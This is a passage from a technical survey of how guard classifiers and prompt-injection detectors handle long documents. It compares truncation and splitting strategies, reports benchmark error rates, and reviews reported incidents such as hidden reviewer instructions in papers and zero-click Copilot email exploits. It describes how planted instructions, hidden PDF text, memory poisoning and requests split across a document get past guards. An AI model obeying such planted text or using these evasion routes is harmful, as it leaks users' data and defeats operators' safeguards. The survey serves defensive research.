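Operators who can make only one classifier call per document still have to decide which part to keep. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), which predates guard models, compared ways to fit long articles into the 512-token limit of BERT, an early language model. Keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens gave the best results on a set of film reviews and a set of news articles. The reasoning was that key information is usually at the beginning and end of an article, but someone hiding a harmful passage has no reason to put it there.

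In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (November 2026) varied the position of the important text in inputs to Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as whether a message is positive or how urgent a request is. By default, Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question, and drops the end of anything longer. They placed short texts with known answers at seven positions in documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the released model and for a version trained further on short texts.

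| What the model read | Released model | Trained on short texts |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning only (default) | 28% | 33% |
| End only | 32% | 33% |
| Half from each end | 34% | 39% |
| Sentences sharing words with the question | 32% | 41% |
| Up to 2,048 tokens at once | 33% | 39% |
| Overlapping windows of 312 tokens | 40% | 46% |

Reading just the beginning or just the end of a document worked only when the relevant text was there. Reading both ends missed relevant text in the middle. Accuracy with overlapping windows hardly depended on where the relevant text was, but this method took six calls for the shorter documents and eleven for the longer ones.

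Even 40% is a poor result, because on the study's larger set of questions, guessing at random would score 27.0% and always choosing each question's most common answer would score 35.6%. The released model was easily distracted. Its accuracy fell from about 60% when the relevant text came first to 38% when 100 tokens of office notices preceded it, even though the model could read the whole document. Khan and T think windows helped mainly by giving the model less text to be distracted by.

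In the experiment, as in the guard tests, a model could overlook a short passage even when the whole document fit in its window. The accuracy figures do not apply to guards, because none of the questions was about safety. Every document also contained a relevant passage, so the experiment did not measure false alarms on harmless documents.

The rule for combining windows would also need to change. For multiple-choice questions, Laya's software keeps the answer from the window where the model is most confident. In a long report with one planted sentence, a guard might be very confident that dozens of segments are safe, and this rule could discard the one correct unsafe result. For yes/no questions, Laya's software instead takes the highest probability of "yes", which is equivalent to using the maximum segment score. The study gives no separate results for this yes/no rule.

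Further training on long documents may be an alternative to splitting them. Khan and T trained another version of Laya on examples that included long documents. When the relevant text was inside its window, this version answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 41% for the version trained only on short texts. The advantage disappeared when the surrounding text resembled the passages the model was supposed to judge. They did not test this version with overlapping windows, so it is unclear whether splitting would still have helped.

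### Lengths and kinds of harm

For the guards that Chen and colleagues tested, splitting starts to help at about 1,000 words, and its advantage grows with length up to 32,768 words, less than half the length of the 100,000-token report. Some of the prompts filled with harmful exchanges were longer, at up to 58,000 words, but they contained far more harmful text than a report with one dangerous passage.

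The evidence on splitting long inputs is strongest for harmful requests and answers that a guard can recognize without the rest of the document. For planted instructions, DeFuse shows that very short windows can rank documents of up to 2,000 words well, but only for one family of attacks. When Liu and colleagues tested other injection detectors, smaller segments generally reduced misses and increased false alarms.

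None of these experiments shows that splitting helps when the harm depends on a relationship between distant parts of a document. The closest test is answer-checking, where windowed scores did worse than a single score from the end of the input. Chunked detection still includes one reading of the whole document, which might catch such a relationship, but that reading becomes less reliable as documents get longer.

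## Benchmarks built from papers, résumés, emails and code

In most of the experiments so far, researchers hid a passage in unrelated text. LongPIBench, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, plants instructions in documents that people might really give to an AI system. These instructions serve someone with an obvious motive, such as an author who wants a paper accepted.

| Task | What the protected model must do | What the planted text is meant to cause | Real documents |
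|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | List strengths and weaknesses, then rate the paper from 1 to 9 | A rating of 8 or 9 | Rejected submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference |
| Résumé screening | Compare a candidate with a job description | A "qualified" decision | Résumés from a careers website |
| Email summary | Summarize a thread and draft a reply | A link chosen by the attacker in the summary | Emails from the company Enron |
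| Code review | Comment on a change and decide whether to approve it | Approval | Changes submitted on GitHub |

Each task also has 100 synthetic documents written by GPT-5. For the papers, the model wrote one section at a time and received a summary of the earlier sections, which kept the text coherent. Documents in the benchmark run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

Liu and colleagues tried several kinds of planted text on undefended models but used only one, authority spoofing, in the main tests of defenses. This text is written as if it came from someone with authority, such as a conference organizer or a senior engineer. The version for paper review is about 130 words long, so it would fit easily in a 512-token segment.

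On its own, the protected model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave a rating of 8 or 9 to 3% of clean papers and to every paper with the planted text. In code review, the attack succeeded 53% of the time when the text was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last. A guard that reads only the beginning of a document would miss text planted later, where the attack worked better.

### What the detectors flagged and missed

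The next table gives the lowest and highest error rates of nine detectors across the four tasks.

| Detector | Type | Harmless synthetic documents flagged | Synthetic attacks missed | Harmless real documents flagged | Real-document attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Small text classifier | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding detector | Classifier that reads a numerical summary of the text | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
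| DistilBERT | Small text classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0–3% |
| Known-answer detection | Language model that must give a set answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | Language model fine-tuned for detection | 54–100% | 0–14% | 63–100% | 0–7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Small text classifier | 41–95% | 0–5% | 46–100% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Reads a language model's attention patterns | 23–43% | 0–21% | 17–53% | 0–50% |
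| Prompt Guard 1 | Small text classifier | 0–4% | 37–98% | 0–2% | 33–100% |
| PIShield | Activation probe | 0% | 13–85% | 0% | 18–74% |

The first four detectors were useless because they classified nearly every document the same way. Prompt Guard 2 missed almost no attacks, but it flagged an average of 71% of harmless synthetic documents, so an operator who blocked flagged files would reject most uploads.

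PIShield did better than the overall results suggest. It caught 56% of the synthetic attacks on average and flagged none of the 400 harmless synthetic documents, so its false positive rate on such documents is probably below 1%. Its recall ranged from 15% for emails to 87% for code.

The attack's position may have helped PIShield. According to Szczepaniak and colleagues, it reads a language model's internal state at the last token of the input. Liu and colleagues' default success rates are identical to those in their end-of-document test, so they seem to have planted the attack text near the end by default. PIShield might do worse if that text were thousands of tokens earlier.

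### Did the detectors read the planted text?

Liu and colleagues do not say whether the detectors in these tests truncated long documents, split them or processed them whole, but the error rates give some evidence. A detector that never receives the planted text must give a document the same verdict whether or not the text is there, so its false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%.

The rates of the first four detectors in the table add up to 100% on the synthetic documents, so these detectors may never have received the planted text. Truncation is a plausible explanation for DeBERTa, which appears to be one of ProtectAI's 512-token classifiers. The sums for Prompt Guard 1 and PIShield are far below 100%, so both detectors received at least some of the planted text.

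Length does not explain DistilBERT's false alarms. Liu excluded what appears to be the same model from the tests on agents' tool outputs because it flagged every harmless README excerpt. It even flagged two of five plain sentences such as a remark about nice weather.

Known-answer detection tells a language model to give a particular answer, adds the document, and flags the document if the model doesn't give that answer. An attack can divert the model from this instruction, but a long harmless document might do so too, and the detector would then flag it by mistake.

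Prompt Guard 2's false alarms are harder to explain. Liu found that the detector's two sizes flagged 0% and 0.6% of harmless tool outputs from the AgentDojo benchmark, and 0.1% to 0.3% of ordinary text passages. A 15,000-token paper contains about 30 segments of 512 tokens. If the detector's errors were independent and each segment had the same false positive rate as Liu's passages, it would flag only 3% to 9% of such papers, but it flagged 75% in LongPIBench.

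The opposite is true of Prompt Guard 1. Liu's 5.8% rate for ordinary text predicts false alarms on 83% of such papers, but Liu and colleagues report 4%. The two studies therefore disagree about which version raises more false alarms. Liu added together Prompt Guard 1's injection and jailbreak scores, which may explain part of the difference. The studies may also have used different thresholds, or one may contain a labeling mistake. An operator should test both versions on harmless documents before choosing between them.

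### Why splitting had worse results

Liu and colleagues also split the documents, ran the detectors on each segment and applied the any-segment rule. For most detectors, smaller segments reduced misses but raised false alarms. No detector balanced the two well at any segment size.

This seems to conflict with the improvement Chen and colleagues got by splitting inputs that contained harmful requests. Their method also raised more false alarms, but more than half of their test inputs were unsafe, so those alarms had a limited effect on the overall score. The two studies also differed in at least four ways that could have affected the results.

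A safety classifier can often recognize a dangerous request by its subject, but an instruction to approve a code change has no dangerous subject and resembles many requests in ordinary emails and code comments. Splitting a document can also remove the context that shows who is speaking to whom.

Splitting a long input helps a detector notice a passage only if the detector can recognize that passage in a short text. It doesn't fix a detector that flags harmless text, such as remarks about the weather. Chen and colleagues split inputs for guards that were language models with seven or eight billion parameters and already performed well on short inputs, while several of the LongPIBench detectors are far smaller.

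**Threshold.** Liu and colleagues report error rates without AUROC, so it is unclear whether thresholds adjusted for document length would have worked better.

Lowering the threshold may not catch many of the missed attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on several kinds of attack. On average, the detectors put the probability that a missed input was an attack at 1% or less. Truncation may explain some of these low scores, since Biswas planted instructions at the end of documents and kept at most 512 tokens of each input.

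Chen and colleagues removed Wikipedia passages that guards flagged, but papers, emails and code can contain any kind of text. Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of ordinary passages. At that rate, about 69% of harmless 30-segment documents would trigger a false alarm if errors were independent. Formatting can cause false alarms too, as the detector PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README files but only 5.6% after Liu removed their markup. Splitting a code change or a long email thread may therefore produce many more false alarms than splitting an encyclopedia article.

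Researchers could separate these explanations by running the guards from Chen and colleagues on LongPIBench, with thresholds set on harmless documents of the same type and length.

### Adding more of the same paper

Two of the defenses in LongPIBench do more than classify text. PromptLocate uses DataSentinel to detect an attack, then looks for the planted passage, removes it and gives the rest of the document to the protected model. MetaSecAlign 8B, which has no separate detector, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that its developers trained to follow the user's instruction and ignore instructions in the document.

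To test the effect of length, Liu and colleagues kept the attack the same and changed how much of the paper the model received. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Text supplied | No defense | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two other sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The undefended model was vulnerable at every length, but the two defenses worked much better on short texts. Most of the decline in their performance came after the first two sections, so a test on a few pages would have greatly overstated their reliability on full papers.

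The last row appears to contain a mistake, because its figures are identical to the averages for all four tasks elsewhere in LongPIBench. For paper review alone, the benchmark lists 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B, so the actual rise was probably steeper. Liu and colleagues also changed the user's instruction slightly to match the sections supplied. They acknowledge that the test can't separate dilution from the effect of the planted text's position.

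PromptLocate's failures on full papers seem to come from its later steps. DataSentinel missed none of the attacks on synthetic papers, but 56% succeeded even after PromptLocate tried to find and remove the planted text. DataSentinel also flagged every harmless synthetic paper, so PromptLocate would search all of them for something to delete. Attack success rates don't measure how much useful text it might remove.

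Long documents may weaken both a guard and the model it protects, so operators may not be able to rely on the model to resist whatever the guard misses. On real résumés, the attack succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign 8B, which was trained to resist planted instructions, but only 42% of the time against the undefended model. Such training therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement on every kind of document.

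### PIArena

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on short and long texts, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the protected model. The next table compares SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, with GovReport, in which the model summarizes government reports. Their texts average 706 and 16,581 units, probably characters, which would be roughly 180 and 4,100 tokens. The planted text was an undisguised instruction.

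| Defense | SQuAD: usefulness without attack | SQuAD: attacks that succeed | GovReport: usefulness without attack | GovReport: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 86% | 0.24 | 85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.96 | 24% | 0.24 | 85% |
| PIGuard | 1.00 | 15% | 0.24 | 80% |
| DataSentinel | 0.99 | 47% | 0.06 | 13% |
| PISanitizer | 0.99 | 4% | 0.24 | 25% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.84 | 1% | 0.22 | 5% |

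The usefulness scores measure answered questions for SQuAD and overlap with a reference summary for GovReport, so they can be compared only within a column.

Prompt Guard and PIGuard stopped most attacks in the short passages and almost none in the reports. Truncation to 512 tokens could explain this, because an average report is about eight times that long. DataSentinel seems to have the opposite problem and mistake long harmless documents for attacks. Its usefulness on harmless reports fell from 0.24 to 0.06, which suggests that it rejected about three quarters of them. LongPIBench found the same tendency.

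*PISanitizer* (2025) describes a defense for long inputs. It lets a language model respond to any instructions in a document, then removes the tokens that received the most attention. The model remained useful on both datasets, but more attacks succeeded in the reports than in the other dataset. The datasets differ in task as well as length, so length may not be the only cause.

SecAlign++, which also trains the model to ignore planted instructions, resisted attacks in these reports much better than MetaSecAlign 8B did in LongPIBench. One reason may be that the attacker in PIArena wants output unrelated to the user's task, such as a phishing link or a false error message. In LongPIBench's paper review, the user already wants a rating, and the attacker only tries to change it.

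Geng and colleagues tested a similar overlap in a question-answering dataset by planting false information that supported a wrong answer. The attack succeeded 58% of the time against SecAlign++ and 81% against PIGuard, the same as with no defense. Some of LongPIBench's difficulty may therefore come from the attacker's goal, although its test with different amounts of the same paper suggests that length matters too.

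### The same questions with longer passages

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) controlled for the task by using the same 694 questions with short and long passages. A language model expanded each short passage to about 4,000 words on the same topic without repeating the answer. The table gives average attack success across five attack types, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the protected model.

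| Defense | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in the text | 43% | 81% |
| RAGDefender, which filters passages by similarity | 52% | 81% |
| User's request repeated after the text | 29% | 25% |
| INDIRECT-PIA, a trained detector that removes planted text | 0% | 0% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Longer passages do not weaken every defense. A reminder lost most of its effect in them, but repeating the request after the text worked about as well at both lengths. INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack at both lengths, but when attacks were disguised as a natural change of topic, the protected model correctly answered only 4% of questions about short passages and 20% of questions about long ones. Phan and colleagues attribute such losses to the removal of text needed for the answer.

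MINE keeps the sentences most relevant to the user's question and drops the rest, whether or not they look suspicious. This suits a question that a few sentences can answer, but a peer reviewer needs the whole paper. When the attacker knew how MINE worked, attack success rose from 5% to 23% as inputs got longer.

### Other attacks, larger models and agents

The detectors in LongPIBench might rank differently against another attack. Szczepaniak and colleagues studied delayed instructions in tool outputs. At a 1% false positive rate, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and PIShield each caught at most 18.8% of the outputs containing these instructions. Liu found that PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on text from BIPIA, including some of the same emails, so its high score there was weak evidence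 of how it would handle other documents.

In LongPIBench's main tests, the defenses also protect just one small model. Larger and newer models are still vulnerable without a defense, with authority spoofing succeeding 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 across the four tasks. But this does not show how well the defenses would protect those models, and Liu and colleagues caution that their results for MetaSecAlign may not apply to its 70-billion-parameter version.

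LongPIBench leaves out agents that work over many steps. *INFUSE* (2026) tests such agents with 19 models and 41,824 runs, planting instructions in places such as file names, file contents and terminal output. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. On a subset chosen for high attack success, they still succeeded about 44% of the time against classifiers designed for chat safety, so a classifier built to catch harmful requests may offer limited protection against instructions in files.

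Models that took longer over harmless tasks in INFUSE tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within each model, however, run length and attack success were almost uncorrelated. The difference between models could reflect how they work or what tools they use, so it is not evidence that more steps make an agent easier to attack.

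## Reported cases involving attachments, spreadsheets and retrieved pages

People had already tried the attack that LongPIBench simulates in its paper-review task. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post work before peer review. Nature also covered the practice that year. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three specified which strengths to praise and which weaknesses to play down.

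These papers didn't all pass through the same checks, because a reviewer who wanted help would have given the paper to a chatbot of their own choice, with whatever checks its maker used. Lin doesn't identify any real review that the hidden text changed, and doesn't discuss whether the papers' length mattered. When Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments, the hidden text made no difference. But Lin cites a study in which manipulation of this kind raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

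One author planned to withdraw a paper containing a hidden message. Another, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*, defended the practice as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin doubts this because a real trap would not need to benefit the author.

The organizers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, used neutral hidden instructions to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that they picked two random phrases for each submitted paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person checked every flagged review, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers involved.

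In each of these 795 cases, a language model followed hidden instructions in a PDF, and no guard stopped it. Only a detector for planted instructions is designed to flag such text, and this would have helped only if the reviewer's chatbot had such a detector and passed the text to it. In the organizers' own tests, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. The organizers suspect that the rate depends partly on how a model reads a PDF.

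### What a person, a guard and a model each read

A PDF or Office file stores much more than the words on the page, and software selects which parts to pass on. A person viewing the file, the guard and the protected model can therefore each get different text.

Howard (2026) gives a harmless example in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. A math quiz showed five questions on the page but contained a sixth in its extractable text. The AI assistants Claude and Codex answered all six. A guard that read the same extracted text would at least have received the extra question.

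*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found that a common extraction tool left out some hidden PDF text that ChatGPT could still read. A guard that relied on this tool would never receive that text, however large its context window.

Conversion can also remove the evidence that someone hid the text. Word strips color and font size from a document before passing it to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so text that is invisible to a reader looks like any other text to the model. Måløy disclosed a flaw that depends on this (*Context Collapse, Part 3*, 2026). Hidden text in a shared Word file could make Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the hidden text into the new file, which could then affect the next document (Constantin, *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, 2026). Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 31, 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed (Joos,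 *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, 2026). Måløy's disclosure omits the exact text of the attack. These accounts attribute the failure to the conversion, not to the document's length.

Sometimes conversion reveals hidden text instead. NeurIPS 2026, another machine learning conference, also planted instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer who saw some of these instructions after converting his PDFs to Word. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the hidden text.

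The table lists places where the versions can differ and what an operator can do about each.

| Place in the file | How versions can differ | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Present in the file but not on the displayed page | Compare the extracted text with an image of the page |
| Comments and tracked changes | Some converters drop them and others merge them into the text | Give the guard and the protected model the same converted text |
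| Hidden sheets, rows and columns | A person may never open them, but a converter may include them | Extract and check all of them |
| Cell order | One converter reads across rows, another down columns | Check cells in the order the model receives them |
| Scanned pages and pictures | They may contain no extractable text | Read the words from the image and check those too |
| Metadata, such as titles and image descriptions | Usually not on the page, but software may add it to the prompt | Check every field that the application passes on |

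Cell order matters most when the operator splits a long sheet. Suppose a spreadsheet has two columns, 1,000 rows and five tokens in each cell. If a converter reads across rows, the two cells in a row are next to each other. If it reads down columns, they are 5,000 tokens apart, or about ten segments apart for a guard with a 512-token window. An assistant that opens the spreadsheet with a tool might read it in another order.

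There are fewer detailed reports about spreadsheets than about emails. *ChatGPT in Google Fogli, il nuovo rischio per i dati aziendali* (Dalia, 2026) covers a June 2026 warning from the security company PromptArmor that planted instructions could put company data at risk through ChatGPT in Google Sheets. The article describes this as a risk, so it is weaker evidence than a report of a flaw that the vendor has confirmed.

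### Comparing the text with the page

Murray built PhantomLint, a tool to find hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. It first searches the extracted text for wording typical of planted instructions. For each suspicious block, it makes an image of the area where the block should appear, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and looks for words that are in the extracted text but missing from the image. It does not flag a security paper that quotes an attack in plain view, because the quotation appears in both the text and the image, whereas a guard that reads only text cannot tell a visible quotation from a hidden instruction.

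PhantomLint raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a rate of about 0.09%. OCR errors caused all three, two of them on text with non-English characters, so the rate could be higher for documents in other languages. The tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. That is too slow for a live chat, but it could work for a journal's submission website, where Lin recommends this kind of test.

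The tool also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, most of them résumés and preprints. This test was fairly easy because Murray found most of the documents by searching for stock phrases, several of which are on the list that PhantomLint uses to flag suspicious blocks. Hidden text written like an ordinary business request might not be flagged, and would then never reach the image comparison. An operator could compare every block instead, but this would take longer and expose more text to OCR errors.

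The comparison also misses instructions inside a scanned page or a picture, because it only finds words that are in the extracted text but not on the page. To catch those instructions, the operator has to run the guard on the OCR text as well.

### Emails and web pages that reached Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, can search the emails and files its user has permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee and obtain confidential data when the employee later asked Copilot a question. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity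 institute, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

Microsoft already had a classifier that looked for planted instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that an email containing such instructions got past it because the email read like a normal request to a human recipient. Two safeguards applied after the classifier also failed, one that removed links from Copilot's answers and one that restricted where images could load from.

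In EchoLeak, the email's length mattered during retrieval. Copilot splits long emails into chunks and retrieves those that seem relevant to the user's question. The United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* both explain that a very long email was more likely to be retrieved. Reddy and Gujral attribute the classifier's miss to the email's wording and do not say how much of the email the classifier received. Truncation could have contributed, but nothing in their account suggests that it did.

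Microsoft tried to fix the Copilot flaw in April 2025, found further problems in May, and finished the repair on its own servers that month. The company told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

The same team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more flaws on December 3, 2026, under the name ReLeak. Attacks on all three began with an email containing hidden instructions. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data could then leave through a web image, a file that Copilot created, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of these attacks. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) also reports that Microsoft has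 patched all three flaws. Cato knew of no real attacks that had used them.

All three attacks started in the same way, so they are not independent failures of the classifier. A successful demonstration shows that an operator shouldn't rely on the classifier alone, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary attacks the classifier stops, because researchers can keep rewording an email until it gets through. As Copilot gained the ability to create files and run code, a missed instruction could do more damage, even if the classifier was no worse than before.

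When a user asked Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, to summarize a web page, hidden text in the page could add instructions to the assistant's long-term memory, according to UNU. The instructions remained after password changes and a switch to another device. The security company Varonis reported the flaw, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* also describes the attack and Microsoft's fix.

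Planted text can also enter a prompt through an assistant's memory. A guard may check a web page when the assistant summarizes it, but if the assistant saves an instruction from the page as a preference, that instruction can appear in a prompt weeks later without the page. Operators therefore need to check text before an assistant saves it to memory and record where it came from.

| Flaw | Source of the planted text | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Was length shown to matter? |
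|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | January 2025 | May 2025 | For retrieval, but not for detection |
| CoSnitch | Web page | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | No |
| Word flaw | Shared document | March 2026 | Not by July 28, 2026 | No |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Email | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, November 11 and November 15, 2026 | No |

### When to check retrieved text

Suppose an assistant stores a 100,000-token report as 196 passages and retrieves five of them for each question. The operator can check the passages when the assistant stores them, when it retrieves them, or after it adds them to the prompt.

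Checking a document when it is stored takes 196 calls to the guard, but this happens only once and no user is waiting. This leaves time for slow methods such as comparing the text with an image of the page. But the result can go out of date if someone edits the document or the operator switches to a better guard. An assistant that opens live web pages may never store them.

Checking at retrieval covers the current version of the text. It takes five calls per question, so after 40 questions the total exceeds the 196 calls needed to check everything at storage. Saving the verdicts on unchanged passages would avoid most of this repetition. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.5% per question, compared with 18% when checking all 196 passages. At either stage, the operator can limit the harm from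 a false alarm by withholding only the flagged passage instead of the whole report.

Both of these checks examine each passage separately, so they can miss a meaning that appears only when the protected model processes the passages together. Only a check on the assembled prompt examines the passages in combination.

The assembled prompt is also the hardest text to check. Dilution is greatest there, and a detector could mistake the operator's own instructions or the user's request for an attack. The guard needs information about which parts came from outside, and an application loses that information when it joins everything into one block of text.

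Current guidance, including the NVIDIA and Microsoft advice described earlier, is to use several checkpoints. Reddy and Gujral recommend filtering outside content before it reaches the model and labeling it so that the model treats it as information, not as instructions. They also recommend using the source of each piece of content to decide what data the assistant may access. They acknowledge that stricter separation could make Copilot ignore some relevant information.

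Labels may not be enough for long documents, since Phan and colleagues found that a reminder to ignore planted instructions lost most of its effect in long passages. Adir Gruss of Aim Security told Goldman that the basic flaw is that agents process trusted and untrusted data together, and that a lasting fix would require a redesign. Until then, limits on what the assistant can send out are useful because they can still work when a guard misses something.

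None of these checkpoints helps with text that the guard never receives, such as a file over a size limit or one that a gateway passes by reference.

### How common these attacks are

Lin calls the count of 18 papers "a lower bound, not an incidence estimate". The search could find only public papers that used familiar phrases. An author could hide an instruction during peer review and delete it before posting the paper. This may have happened at ICML 2025, where the organizers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers but PhantomLint found none in the versions available later. The tool may also have missed them.

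Attackers are also trying the technique outside academia. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. This finding doesn't show that any of the attacks worked.

The ICML 2026 trap comes closest to a measurement because the organizers put a hidden instruction in every paper. If models followed it 80% of the time, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 1,000 reviews in which someone gave a model the PDF and kept its wording. But nobody knows how many other reviewers removed the instruction or rewrote the model's answer. The organizers also wanted the instruction to work, so the result doesn't show how often malicious authors hide instructions in their papers.

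The four Copilot entries in the table do not show that Microsoft's assistants are less secure than their competitors. Copilot is widely used, it has access to valuable data, and researchers have studied it closely. Microsoft also publishes records of flaws in its online services, which makes those flaws easier to count.

Such records confirm that a flaw existed, but they can omit most of what an operator would want to know about the guard. INCIBE's description of EchoLeak, for example, is a single sentence that doesn't mention a classifier. To find out whether truncation caused a miss, a company would have to save the guard's verdict and the exact text it received, then compare that text with what the protected model read.

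## Harmful meaning spread across a document

A guard can receive every word and still miss harm that arises only when parts of the document are combined. Suppose a care plan lists one medicine on page 4 and adds another on page 50. Each is safe alone, but they are dangerous together. A guard that scores the pages separately will pass both, and no rule for combining those scores can reliably detect the danger, as the earlier example with two statements proved.

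*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers got past an earlier pair of Anthropic's classifiers by spreading a harmful request across a longer input. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that guards that truncate or split long inputs can miss malicious prompts they reliably detect in short ones.

Harmful meaning can also be split between text and images. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses 167 test items in which an image and a question are each harmless alone but harmful together. It also pairs each image and each question with a harmless substitute for the other. The any-segment rule fails here too, because flagging either the image or the question would also flag a harmless pair. An operator would have the same problem with an uploaded report if one guard read the text and another read the charts.

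### Why a larger window may not be enough

Pages 4 and 50 of the care plan are 69,000 to 138,000 tokens apart by Anthropic's estimate, so a guard that scores segments separately would need a window at least that long to catch the combination.

A guard that sees every part still has to connect them and recognize that the result is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 100 harmful requests. Some inputs stated the request outright, while others required the model to infer it from incomplete parts. In inputs of 64,000 tokens, the models responded safely to 95% of the stated requests but only 42% of the implied ones. Even the lower figure may overstate the models' safety, because a response counted as safe unless it completely fulfilled the request.

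With no surrounding text, the models responded safely to every stated request but to only 55% of implied ones, so length was not the main cause of the failures.

The models also seemed able to combine the parts. One model, GPT-oss-20b, correctly reconstructed 95% to 100% of harmless requests that the researchers had split in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, it responded safely to only 40% to 53% of the harmful ones.

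These were protected models answering a user, and a guard might do better because it only has to look for harm. But guards are usually smaller, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models asked to pick out harmful sentences recognized implied harm less consistently than explicit harm. A guard that scores segments separately might also catch some divided requests, since at least one part hinted at harm in 161 of the 300 sets of parts that Fu and colleagues made, though the other 139 contained no hint.

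Raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its share of safe responses at 64,000 tokens from 12% to 63%. But a guard that reasoned this much would delay every request and might still miss many cases.

Extra safety training raised one small model's share of safe responses to implied requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused in another test from 1.6% to 41%.

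### Judging the reply with the prompt in view

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The reply classifier could not see the prompt, so the system judged the two separately and could miss a meaning that depended on both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the system's weakness to this separation.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which works as follows:

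1. The classifier reads the prompt by itself, as an ordinary input guard would.
2. If the prompt passes, the protected model begins its reply, and the classifier judges the new tokens in batches.
3. For each batch, the classifier has the whole conversation in view. The system stores its calculations for the prompt, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again each time.
4. If the classifier flags the exchange, the system stops the reply.

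This design relies on the protected model to combine the parts. The model often has to bring scattered information together to answer, so a few sentences of its reply may contain what the prompt spread over many pages. A summary of the care plan, for example, might mention both medicines in the same line. Cunningham and colleagues found that distributed requests often became detectable once the model started to respond. A concentrated reply may also reduce dilution, although they did not measure this in their red-teaming.

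Cunningham and colleagues judged whole exchanges with their standard input classifier, which needed no special training. It does need a long context window, because the prompt and the reply must both fit.

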